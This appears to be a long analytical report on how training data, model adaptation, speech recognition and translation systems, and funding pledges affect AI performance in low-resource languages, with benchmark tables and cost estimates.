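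Google charged by the character for a test version of its PaLM 2 model in 2023, but it charges by the token for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

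## Which data and training methods raise weak languages, and whether each needs its own model

A fairer tokeniser would lower the price of using a model in Yoruba, but it would not improve the model's Yoruba. Better answers require more text or speech in the language, or a better way of training on the data that exists. Most languages probably do not need their own model, but nearly all need their own data, because adapting a model to some languages does little for the others.

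### Collecting text and speech

The web is the cheapest source of text. FineWeb2, a web collection, covers more than 1,000 languages but has very little text in most of them. For *AfriqueLLM*, a family of open-weight models adapted to African languages, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) pooled FineWeb2 with two other web collections and picked the 20 African languages with the most text. They found 5.3 billion tokens of Afrikaans, 258 million of Yoruba and 93 million of Oromo, although Oromo has several times as many native speakers as Afrikaans.

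When a language has too little data on the web, someone has to pay people to speak or write it. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) describe several projects that collect such data in *Omnilingual ASR*, a report on Meta's speech recognition system. The Gates Foundation supports African Next Voices, a consortium led by Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria. The consortium aims to record tens of thousands of hours of speech in up to 20 of Africa's most spoken languages. VAANI is collecting natural speech in over 100 languages of the Indian subcontinent. Common Voice, Mozilla's volunteer project, has grown to well over 300 languages, partly because a fund that Meta supported helped more than 170 new language communities join.

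Meta also commissioned recordings in over 300 languages that had few or none. It planned to collect ten hours per language from ten native speakers, who talked freely in response to questions such as whether a few close friends are better than many acquaintances. The work was slow, and some speakers were not comfortable writing their language, so typists transcribed the recordings or someone later typed up handwritten notes. The most common serious fault in the transcripts was text that did not match the recording. Meta also asked speakers to check samples from 206 languages and found that 20 were labeled as the wrong language.

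Recordings are useful for training speech recognition but are a poor substitute for written text. At 150 words a minute, ten hours of speech contains 90,000 words. Even 1,000 hours would yield only 9 million, far less text than the web has in Oromo. A language model for a mainly oral language therefore cannot rely on transcripts alone.

### Text written by machines

Developers can also produce more training text with machine translation, and the direction of translation affects what the model learns. In back-translation, a program translates real Wolof into English, and the developer trains a model to turn that English back into the original Wolof. Any translation mistakes are in the English, so the model still practises writing real Wolof. Translating English pages into Wolof adds subjects that few people have written about in Wolof, such as software or virology, but the model learns to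 repeat any mistakes in the translated Wolof.

Yu and colleagues took the second route for part of their data. They had GPT-4.1 translate English documents on ten subjects, along with worked mathematics problems, into 17 African languages, which produced 324 million tokens. They conclude that such data is effective for larger models, but their experiments only weakly support this. In the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model they used to test data mixtures, adding the translations to a mixture of African text, code and mathematics changed no score by more than a point. They did not run that comparison in the 12-billion-parameter model. Instead, they added the translations to a mixture that also contained parallel sentences, which raised the mathematics score by 1.8 points and hardly changed the scores for translation or exam knowledge.

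Training on code and mathematics made a clearer difference, although little or none of this material was in African languages. Training the smaller model on web text alone raised its score on African-language mathematics problems from 9.3 to 10.7 percent. Training it on web text plus 2 billion tokens of code and mathematics raised the score to 14.7 percent.

Bad translations also enter the training data by accident, through the machine-translated web pages that Global Voices described. Small Wikipedias are especially vulnerable, because one enthusiast with a translation program can add more articles than all the fluent editors together. Developers often rely heavily on Wikipedia for small languages, and repetition makes the damage worse. In the *AfriqueLLM* mixture, each Yoruba page appeared about four times, along with any mistakes on it. Developers then train new translation programs on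 the same pages.

Filtering removes some of this, but it can discard most of the data. Yu and colleagues started with a billion pairs of matching sentences from a public collection and scored them with a program built to judge translations involving African languages. Only 4 million pairs, or 0.4 percent, passed. Adding even these to the final mixture lowered all four of the 12-billion-parameter model's scores by 0.1 to 1.3 points. Drops this small could be chance, but there is no reason here to think that more pairs of this quality would help. For a small language, paying fluent speakers to correct or delete bad pages may help more than generating new pages.

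### How developers adapt an existing model

Few organisations can afford to train a large model from nothing, so most start with an open-weight model and change it. They can combine several methods:

- **Continued pretraining** resumes the model's original training, on text in the new language.
- **Vocabulary extension** adds tokens for the new language. The model knows nothing about a new token at first, so this has to go with further pretraining.
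- **Instruction tuning** uses requests and answers in the new language. *Aya Model* (2024) describes the largest early effort, in which over 3,000 people from 110 countries helped to cover 101 languages.
- **Merging** averages the parameters of two versions of the same model, such as the original and the adapted one. If a parameter is 0.2 in the original and 0.6 in the adapted version, an equal merge sets it to 0.4.

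Training a model on new text can damage what it already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers usually protect against this by mixing in some of the old material. Yu and colleagues, for example, included about a billion tokens each of English, French, Portuguese and Arabic. Another safeguard is to merge models. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports that the developers of SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asia, did this between training stages of version 3.5.

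Fine-tuning on small amounts of data achieved little in an older study, *Bridging the Gap* (Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues, 2025). The study translated two English benchmarks into eight African languages, including Amharic, Igbo and Bambara, and fine-tuned more than 400 model versions on the translations. The best open-weight starting point was Llama 3 70B. Training in a language improved performance in that language by 5.6 percent on average and in other languages by 2.9 percent. Professional translation of 688 medical questions cost $11,232. The translated questions made a useful test, but the training sets were much too small to teach a model a language.

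### What continued pretraining gained and lost

*AfriqueLLM* used far more text, about 25 billion tokens in its final mixture. Yu and colleagues trained several base models on this mixture and tested them on seven tasks, including mathematics, exam questions, reading and translation. The table gives average scores, but the English averages cannot include translation from English, so they are not directly comparable with the African ones.

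| Base model | African languages, before | African languages, after | English, before | English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 49.4 | 68.1 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.3 | 47.9 | 59.1 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 | 58.8 | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 | 59.1 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 | 63.6 | 83.4 | 79.9 |

The Qwen models gained most, although they started with the least knowledge of African languages. Yu and colleagues think that general ability matters more than earlier familiarity with the languages and that a strong model can transfer its skills once it has enough text to learn from. Qwen also had the most room to improve. Llama lost more than a tenth of its English score, which would matter to a school that teaches in two languages.

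The gains were uneven across tasks and languages. About three quarters of Gemma 3 12B's net gain came from translation. Its score on knowledge exams rose by less than a point, and it got worse at sorting texts by topic. Its average score rose from 43.6 to 54.6 in Yoruba and from 41.4 to 54.5 in Oromo, but slipped from 66.8 to 66.3 in Swahili, where it already performed fairly well. Continued pretraining seems to help most in languages a model can barely read, and 93 million tokens of Oromo were enough to raise the Oromo score.

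The adapted Qwen 14B also beat Gemma 3 27B, a general model nearly twice its size, by 63.6 to 60.7. That lead came from translation and mathematics. Gemma did slightly better on four of the other five tasks.

Yu and colleagues used up to 64 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. At the efficiency they report, training a model with 14 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens would take roughly 2,000 chip-hours, or a day and a half on 64 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, the final run would cost about $6,000. Trial runs, data preparation and salaries would cost much more, but a university could afford the computing.

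Repeating the adaptation for each new base model may be the bigger expense. Between Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5, the 4-billion-parameter model's average in the 20 languages rose from 31.5 to 46.0 without any regional training. That gain was more than half of what adaptation had added to the older version. This gives some support to the view that general models will close the gap, but adapting the newer model still raised its average to 57.1. A team that keeps its cleaned data can reuse it to adapt each new base model.

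The clearest result is that five languages outside the training mixture (Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof) improved only after text in them was added. Qwen 3.5 4B averaged 32.3 on these five before adaptation to the 20 languages and 32.0 after it. Yu and colleagues then added text in 30 more languages, including the five, and their average rose to 48.6. The average for the original 20 stayed at 58.3, so adding languages did not noticeably reduce performance on the earlier ones, even in a small model.

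### Why the adapted models made poor tutors

Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite result in *AFRILANGTUTOR*. They tested models as tutors for people learning ten African languages, with GPT-5.2 grading the answers. *AfriqueLLM*'s version of Gemma 3 12B scored 32.3 percent, compared with 59.9 percent for the ordinary Gemma 3 12B. The African version of Llama 8B scored 33.4 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the ordinary Llama 3 8B. Even a general one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 50.7 percent.

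The comparison was probably unfair. Belay and colleagues write that every model they tested had instruction tuning, but Yu and colleagues describe theirs as pretrained models without any. Such a model may never answer the learner's question, however good its Yoruba. The tutoring was also in English, for English speakers, and most of the adapted models had lost some English, a mismatch that Belay and colleagues offer as one explanation. The experiment is good evidence that such a model should be taught to answer requests before students use it, but weak evidence that continued pretraining harms its African languages. Yu and colleagues say that good instruction data for African languages is scarce.

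Belay and colleagues scanned or downloaded bilingual dictionaries with about 195,000 entries, had native speakers check them, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write tutoring conversations around the entries. The dictionaries supplied correct meanings, so Gemini had to generate less on its own. Training on these conversations, and then on pairs of better and worse answers, raised Llama 3 8B's score from 58.5 to 69.9 percent and Gemma 3 12B's from 59.9 to 65.9. Gemini wrote the training and test conversations in the same way, so some of the gain may come from imitating its style.

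A fair test of the two approaches would give the original and the adapted Gemma the same instruction tuning, ask both to teach in Hausa, and have Hausa speakers judge the results.

### One broad model or several regional ones

In a broad model, training on one language can improve performance in related languages, and the developer has only one system to secure, test and update. Regional developers argue that having their own models lets them choose the data, keep the system running if a foreign company changes its terms, and prioritise tasks that matter locally. A smaller model with a suitable tokeniser can also be much cheaper to run, as Sarvam's low costs for Odia showed.

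Many regional models are adapted from general ones, so the two are not strict alternatives. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such project, which began at AI Singapore. For version 4, its developers trained a Gemma model on about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages, roughly 20 times as many as *AfriqueLLM* used. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) starts from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. On SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, adaptation raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 46.1 to 51.6 and the 120-billion-parameter model's from 49.3 to 63.4. The project combined continued pretraining with instruction tuning, so these scores do not show how much each contributed. They do show that a regional team can still improve a strong general model by a lot.

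Uppadhyay and colleagues gave regional and general models the same tests. Sarvam builds its models for India, while Aya Expanse and Tiny Aya are multilingual models from Cohere. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) describes Tiny Aya, which has 3.35 billion parameters and supports more than 70 languages across five regions. The table gives average scores by resource class.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
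|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (general) | 122 | 51.3 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 79.3 | 80.6 |
| Sarvam-105B | 105 | 51.4 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 61.7 | 74.7 |
| Aya Expanse | 32 | 47.3 | 48.2 | 64.6 | 69.4 | 80.8 |
| Sarvam-30B | 30 | 24.4 | 35.5 | 32.0 | 35.0 | 44.8 |
| GPT-OSS (general) | 20 | 45.9 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 55.8 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (general) | 4 | 36.1 | 41.3 | 49.8 | 66.9 | 73.5 |
| Tiny Aya | 3.5 | 28.8 | 37.1 | 45.3 | 55.1 | 65.8 |

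Models described as multilingual do not necessarily perform better across languages than other models of similar size. Tiny Aya scored below the similarly sized Qwen model in every class, and Chen and Jumelet found that it also handled grammar better in the best-resourced languages. Apertus, an open model for many languages developed at Swiss institutions (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), averaged 38.5 percent with 70 billion parameters on the local exams in INCLUDE-2.0, compared with 54.5 percent for Llama 3.1 at the same size.

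Sarvam-105B did better. It matched the large Qwen model in class 1, perhaps because five of the 15 tests use only Indian languages. Both models averaged about 65 percent on the reasoning tests, but Sarvam's scores were more even across languages. Its lower scores elsewhere are not a serious weakness in a model made for India, since most of the languages tested are spoken outside India. A buyer in Odisha would need the Odia scores, which these averages do not show.

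These comparisons favour general models for accuracy, unless a region has enough money and data to train a large model well. But a ministry that must keep medical records on its own computers cannot use a commercial model that runs only on a company's servers, however good its Yoruba is. That ministry should instead compare an open-weight general model with the same model after local training. The results from *AfriqueLLM* and SEA-LION both favour local training, provided that instruction tuning follows. One model for a region also makes more sense than one per language, because *AfriqueLLM* could add 30 languages without visibly weakening its performance on the first 20.

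### Speech recognition in 1,600 languages

Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, transcribes more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier system covered. Keren and colleagues first trained it on 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts, so that it learned which sounds tend to occur together in human languages. They then trained it on recordings with transcripts and added a component that writes the text one character at a time, much as a language model does. A language with a few hours of transcribed speech can therefore benefit from what the system learned from other languages.

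The table shows in how many languages the largest version got fewer than 10 percent of characters wrong.

| Transcribed speech used in training | Languages tested | Under 10% errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 | 95% |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 | 95% |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 | 36% |

Quality holds up until a language has less than about ten hours of data, then falls steeply. The last group's average error rate was 18 percent. Even the 10 percent threshold is generous, because at that rate almost half of all six-letter words would contain a mistake if mistakes fell at random, though real mistakes tend to cluster.

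The results for the middle group also depend on the kind of speech. Much of the test material comes from a collection of mostly religious readings in over 1,000 languages. In one experiment, a version of the system got 2.9 percent of characters wrong on those readings and 20.3 percent wrong on Meta's own recordings of people talking freely. The two sets cover different languages, so the kind of speech does not explain the whole difference. Somebody planning a telephone service for farmers should still expect an error rate closer to the second figure until they have tested the system with callers.

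On the 81 languages in one common test that OpenAI's Whisper also covers, Meta's Omnilingual ASR had an average error rate of 5.6 percent, compared with 22.6 percent for Whisper. Whisper was still more accurate in 10 of the 34 most widely spoken languages in the comparison. The smallest version of Omnilingual ASR, which has 300 million parameters and can run on low-power devices, also had a lower average error rate than Whisper on this test.

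The system can also transcribe a language it was never trained on. A speaker supplies a few recordings with transcripts, which a special version of the system uses as examples. Keren and colleagues tested this by leaving 32 languages out of training. With ten examples the error rate was 14.4 percent, compared with 26.3 percent for the best version that used none. In German, one of the languages left out, a version without examples wrote "vas komt als nekstes" for "was kommt als nächstes" (what comes next). The output matched the sounds but not the spelling, and examples are an easy way to supply the correct spelling. A community can provide them without a research laboratory or a large archive.

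### Translation in 1,600 languages

In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) extended Meta's Llama 3 to translate about as many languages. They enlarged its vocabulary to 256,000 tokens and continued its pretraining on web text, Bible translations, back-translations and sentence pairs that a program had found online. Linguists and translators also wrote new parallel text for 108 languages that had extremely little of it. The team produced two designs: OMT-LLaMA, which works like an ordinary language model, and OMT-NLLB, which has separate parts for reading and writing.

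The test was to translate the Bible into English from 1,560 languages. A program estimated how people would rate each translation on a scale where 5 is perfect. A score of 2.5, which the researchers call passable, means that the translation conveys the core meaning of most sentences.

| System | Good (3.5 or more) | Passable (2.5 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, Meta's earlier system | about 130 | 221 |
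| OMT-NLLB | about 130 | 416 |
| OMT-LLaMA | about 130 | 440 |

The new systems can more or less understand almost twice as many languages as before, but the number they understand well has not increased. *Omnilingual MT* describes them as close to solving understanding for all 1,600 languages, but by these estimates OMT-LLaMA is passable in only 28 percent. The Bible is also a favourable test because the training data included Bible translations, so the systems would probably do worse on a medical leaflet.

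Generating text in a weak language is harder for models than understanding it. Earlier models produced text clearly better than random in only 300 to 400 target languages, while OMT-LLaMA did so in about 1,200. This is a very low standard, and the researchers say that no automatic measure can show whether the output in most of these languages is natural or grammatical. People also rated translations in 57 language pairs. For translation from well-resourced into low-resource languages, OMT-LLaMA averaged 2.99 and the strongest competitor 1.61. The gains between French and Wolof were among the largest, but both systems mostly got the lowest possible rating from Spanish into Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico.

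Alastruey and colleagues also compared two ways to improve particular languages afterwards, fine-tuning and retrieval. They tested both on 20 of the hardest languages, including Yoruba, Wolof and Shan, and scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched human ones. In retrieval, the system looks up similar sentences that people have already translated and adds them to the new request as examples. The model's parameters do not change, so retrieval cannot overwrite what the model learned in training.

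| Model | Into the 20 languages | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| OMT-LLaMA | 24.1 | 29.9 |
| with fine-tuning | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| with retrieval | 26.8 | 36.2 |
| with both | 29.3 | 36.7 |
| Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 20.7 |
| with both | 20.1 | 27.9 |

Fine-tuning helped the model write these languages, and retrieval helped it read them. Ordinary Llama with both methods still did worse than OMT-LLaMA with neither. A group that wants a good Wolof translator would therefore do better to start from a broad translation model, rather than a general one, and add its own sentences. The model doesn't have to be large, since OMT models with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched or beat a general model with 70 billion.

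### Matching the remedy to the language

Languages in classes 4 and 5 already have enough text, so collecting more Japanese web pages, for example, would do little to stop an agent from deleting the wrong contact. Speakers of these languages gain most when developers stop discarding the text that exists, give each language a fair share of the tokeniser's vocabulary, and pay for instructions and judges in that language.

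For class 3 languages, money is better spent on local tests, instruction data and collecting facts that English sources leave out. A country such as Indonesia can also reasonably support a regional model like SEA-LION, since it has enough text to adapt each new base model and enough users to justify the work.

Continued pretraining has the strongest record in Class 2 languages. Yoruba, for example, has a few hundred million tokens online, enough for an open-weight model to gain ten points or more, and universities whose staff can check the results. The training mixture should include code and mathematics, and instruction tuning has to follow. Frontier models already do well on exams translated into Yoruba, so continued pretraining will most benefit people who need a model they can run themselves.

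Most languages in class 1 have too little text to justify a separate model. A broad model that covers related languages serves them better, provided its training data also includes their own text. A few thousand well-translated sentences are useful for both retrieval and testing, and neither use requires retraining the model.

More computing power will do very little for class 0 languages. Belay and colleagues cite an estimate that 75 percent of languages have a dictionary and 60 percent a grammar book, so dictionaries are a realistic place to start. Ten hours of transcribed speech would help a spoken service more than any amount of synthetic text, because there is no good model to generate the text and hardly anyone to correct it. Omnilingual ASR accepts only languages with an established writing system, so communities that do not write their language would first have to agree on how to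 spell it. Some will prefer to keep untranscribed recordings.

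## Who should pay, and what has been promised

Making dictionaries and recordings costs money, and many of the people who would benefit have little to spend. Companies will pay for this work in a language only if they expect to earn enough from it or have some other reason to serve its speakers.

### Why companies may spend too little

A language's commercial value depends on its speakers' incomes as well as their number. Hakimov and colleagues combine the two in a measure they call the linguistic economic footprint:

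footprint = sum over countries of (economic output × share of the population that speaks the language)

A language's footprint includes only countries where the language has official status. Suppose 50 million people speak one language in a country that produces $1,000 per person, and 1 million speak another in a country that produces $60,000 per person. Their footprints would be $50 billion and $60 billion, so a company guided by revenue would choose the second language, which has a fiftieth as many speakers.

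In the study's dialogue games, all seven open-weight models tended to score higher in languages with larger footprints. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.78, though only the two highest were statistically significant. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no such pattern (−0.13 and −0.02). GPT-5.4 did about as well in Maltese, Estonian and Latvian, which have the smallest footprints of the 30 languages, as in English. So a small market does not always mean bad service. But these three are official languages of the European Union with fairly prosperous speakers, and the study included no language from sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia.

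The second reason for underspending is that many builders can use the same data at once. *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages*, a blog post from the research institute Center for Global Development, points out that a company that pays for language data and shares it also helps its competitors. Suppose a set of recordings costs $1 million and would earn each of five companies $300,000. Together they would earn $1.5 million, but a company that paid alone would lose $700,000, so each waits for another to pay.

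Keeping the data private avoids helping competitors but forces others to repeat the work. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit for pregnant women and newborns, adapted its service with a private collection of over a million questions and answers. A clinic building its own chatbot may need much the same material and have to collect it again.

### What competition has already achieved

India, Indonesia and Nigeria together have nearly 2 billion people, so companies looking for new users have good reason to serve them. Claude now scores almost as well in Hindi, Indonesian and Yoruba as in English on translated exams, and OpenAI has cut the number of tokens that Hindi needs by about two thirds. Google is funding Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative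 language data sets*, Associated Press). Google has so many Indian users that it may gain enough from better speech data to pay for it, even if its rivals benefit too.

The same companies have done less for other languages. Elizabeth Kelly, who leads Anthropic's work on beneficial uses of AI, told Pollard that its products "lag in many African languages in particular". OpenAI's newer tokeniser brought no improvement for Santali, which millions of Indians speak. According to CircleID's *AI Is Rewriting the Internet. But in Whose Language?*, ChatGPT officially supports 59 languages, fewer than 1 percent of the world's total.

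The improvements may also have causes other than competition. Between two versions of Claude Opus in 2026, scores rose more in Somali than in Yoruba, although Nigeria is a much larger market than Somalia. General progress explains this better than competition for customers does. Competition probably has more influence on what companies offer around a model, such as voice services and cheaper tokens, and there it favours languages like Hindi.

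### The joint commitment of September 2026

On September 21, 2026, 60 organisations promised to work together on the problem. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, Masakhane, the World Bank and Senegal's telecommunications ministry. Within five years, they want an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak under-represented languages to be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice. Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists four areas of work:

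1. **Open data:** build shared language data that any developer can use under open licences.
2. **Measurement:** create tests that track progress towards the goal.
3. **Tools:** turn the data into models and applications that smaller developers can use too.
4. **Safe use:** protect privacy, consent and data sovereignty.

The first and fourth areas may conflict, because a community that wants terms like Te Hiku Media's cannot put its recordings under an ordinary open licence. The signatories will have to decide whether such communities can take part on their own terms.

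The signatories say that AI should work "well enough for speakers to accomplish what matters to them". This is a minimum standard, so they could meet it while AI still worked better in English. They have not yet defined "well enough". The Gates Foundation has warned that a model could translate a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her "water has broken" as "thrown away water". A maternity service would need a standard that rules out such mistakes, while a less strict one could be enough for an app that reports market prices.

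The Gates Foundation's text of the commitment does not specify a sum of money or the languages covered. The partners plan to agree on their governance over the coming year, and a secretariat will track what each has pledged. The foundation had committed $1 billion to AI a week earlier, but that money was for health, education and farming in general. CODI (2026), a coalition for a multilingual internet, also signed the commitment and called on the other signatories to test their systems in low-resource languages and to fund language work as basic infrastructure.

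The goal is a number of people, so the partners could nearly reach it without helping the smallest languages. The roughly 2,000 languages with fewer than 1,000 speakers each have at most 2 million speakers in total, or less than 0.1 percent of 3.4 billion.

### Public programmes and earlier pledges

Governments and international bodies had made similar promises before. The table compares the main ones.

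| Initiative | Legal force | Money | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's recommendation on multilingualism in cyberspace (2003) | Not binding | No fund attached | Guidance for governments |
| European Parliament's resolution on language equality in the digital age (2018) | Not binding | None attached, but the EU later funded related projects | A roadmap for equality by 2030, and models such as EuroLLM |
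| Bhashini, India's language technology programme (2022) | No duty on AI companies | Indian government | Translation and speech tools for public services and developers |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (February 2026) | Voluntary | No sum named | A first joint pledge by leading developers on multilingual testing |

India's programme, Bhashini, has gone furthest towards a usable service, because a public body builds tools and offers them to others. This does not show how well the tools work in each language. Bhashini has signed the joint commitment, but UNESCO is not among the initial signatories.

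The European Parliament called for a large, long-term funding programme for language technology. The EU then paid for several models and a project that drew up a roadmap. Hakimov and colleagues lacked the time and money to include EuroLLM and other EU-funded models in their dialogue games, so the games cannot show whether that spending has worked. The models that did best in Europe's smaller languages were American and closed. The researchers see a choice between accepting dependence on these models and building resources beyond the open web, such as from public broadcasters' archives.

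Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian firms among the signatories of the New Delhi commitments. Meta is not among the initial signatories of the later joint commitment, although it built the speech system that covers 1,600 languages.

Accounts of the New Delhi pledge differ on how much it requires. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear but nonbinding requirement that developers test their models in several languages. *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (Global Government Forum, 2026) describes a promise to collaborate on datasets and tests, with freedom to choose the methods. Under the second account, a company could keep the pledge without testing its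 own model in Hausa, for example.

Bhatia and colleagues want independent researchers to do some of the testing and companies to publish detailed results regularly. They object that companies that grant researchers access can still pick their own evaluators. Publishing these results would be cheap and would let outsiders check whether the pledge had changed anything.

None of these initiatives gives a speaker a claim against an AI company. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does create a binding duty to answer people in the treaty language they write in, but that duty falls on the EU's own institutions, even if a chatbot writes the replies.

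### What one more language costs

Estimates vary by a factor of more than a thousand, because they cover different work:

| What the money buys | Cost per language |
|---|---|
| Machine-written training data and the adaptation of a small model | Under $50 |
| A machine-written test for false statements | $77 |
| A translated exam of 11,829 questions, including running the models | Under $3,000 |
| 1,000 hours of recorded and transcribed speech (illustration) | $84,000 |

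The lowest figure comes from *Kakugo* (2026), a method in which a larger model writes the training material for one with about 3 billion parameters. Up to 50 million tokens at $0.60 per million cost at most $30, and up to five hours of training at $1.30 an hour cost at most $6.50. These amounts leave out any payment to speakers for checking the results.

The method also requires a model that can already write the language. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) used GPT-4 to produce test material in 30 languages, at a cost of $2,310, but had to leave out Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil because even the best models wrote them badly. Newer models can probably write some of those languages well enough. People still have to produce the data for any language that no model can write.

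The speech figure assumes that speakers and transcribers earn $14 an hour, which is what that study paid its human annotators, and that each hour of speech takes five hours to transcribe. Recording and transcribing 1,000 hours of speech therefore takes 6,000 hours of work. Local wages may be much lower, but travel, recruitment and checking would add to the cost. At $14 an hour, 1,000 hours in each of 1,000 languages would cost $84 million, about a twelfth of what the Gates Foundation has committed to AI.

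Some languages need basic digital support first. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* reports that over 6,000 languages lack support on mainstream devices, browsers and applications. Speakers who cannot type their language on a phone will produce little text for a model to learn from.

Spending on data also competes with spending on larger models. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of how skills transfer between languages, estimates that doubling a model's size helps about as much as having 15 times as many web pages in a given language. If a model answers half the questions correctly, doubling its size would raise that share to about 73 percent, while doubling the web pages would raise it to about 56 percent.

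This supports the view that general progress accounts for most of the improvement, at least for skills such as arithmetic that carry over between languages. It is weaker evidence about local facts, which a larger model cannot learn if nobody has written them down. A foundation cannot make OpenAI double the size of its models, but it can pay for recordings. A larger model also costs more every time someone uses it, while developers can reuse a dataset for years.

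### Dividing the bill

Charging users means that nobody else has to subsidise a service they may not want, but it works badly when few people share a fixed cost. A cost of $84,000 comes to less than half a cent each for 20 million speakers, but $84 each for 1,000 speakers. Speakers of some languages already pay more for worse results. In the dialogue games, the median model cost 2.2 times as much to run in Irish as in English and earned 58 percent of its English score, so it earned roughly a quarter as many points per dollar.

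AI developers have a stronger obligation because they earn money from text that other people wrote. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimated that paying for the labour behind the training data would have cost at least ten times as much as training for each of 64 models, and 300 times as much for GPT-4. The writers almost never received anything. However, this argument barely applies to communities with hardly any text online. A company that voluntarily paid to support those languages would also have higher costs than rivals that didn't. A levy on every large developer's revenue would remove that disadvantage, while a charge for each supported language would encourage companies to support fewer.

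States can solve the free-rider problem through taxation, and they already owe their citizens services they can understand. The World Bank argues that closing the gap will take deliberate investment. But the states with the most neglected languages are often poor, and some governments would rather see minority languages disappear. Help from abroad is shrinking. *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI* (Pollard, 2026) reports that 26 of the 34 wealthiest nations cut development aid last year.

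Foundations can pay for work that earns nothing, including work in other countries. They can also change their priorities without asking the speakers who depend on them. The Center for Global Development proposes prizes or an advance market commitment, in which funders set money aside and pay only for results that meet a standard. Such a commitment helped bring pneumococcal vaccines to millions of children. For language data, members of several similar but distant communities would check each contribution, which would make it harder for friends to approve each other's bad work.

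The institute would like to pay people according to how much their data improves services, but admits that no one has yet solved the problem of tracing this through a model's training. Funders could start by paying a fixed price for each hour of recording that passes the check, and more for voices that existing collections lack, such as those of older rural women.

These arguments support splitting the cost by type of work. Developers should pay to test their models in every language they claim to support, since they profit from the claim. A ministry or hospital that replaces staff with a chatbot should pay to make it work in the languages of the people it serves. Developers, richer states and foundations should contribute to a common fund for shared data, because no single user has enough reason to buy the data.

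Part of that fund should be reserved for small languages. Meta's speech recognition becomes much less accurate with less than about ten hours of transcribed speech in a language. At the wages assumed above, ten hours cost $840, so recording and transcribing that much in each of 2,000 languages would take about $1.7 million in wages. Finding the speakers, agreeing on a spelling and getting the community's consent would probably cost far more.
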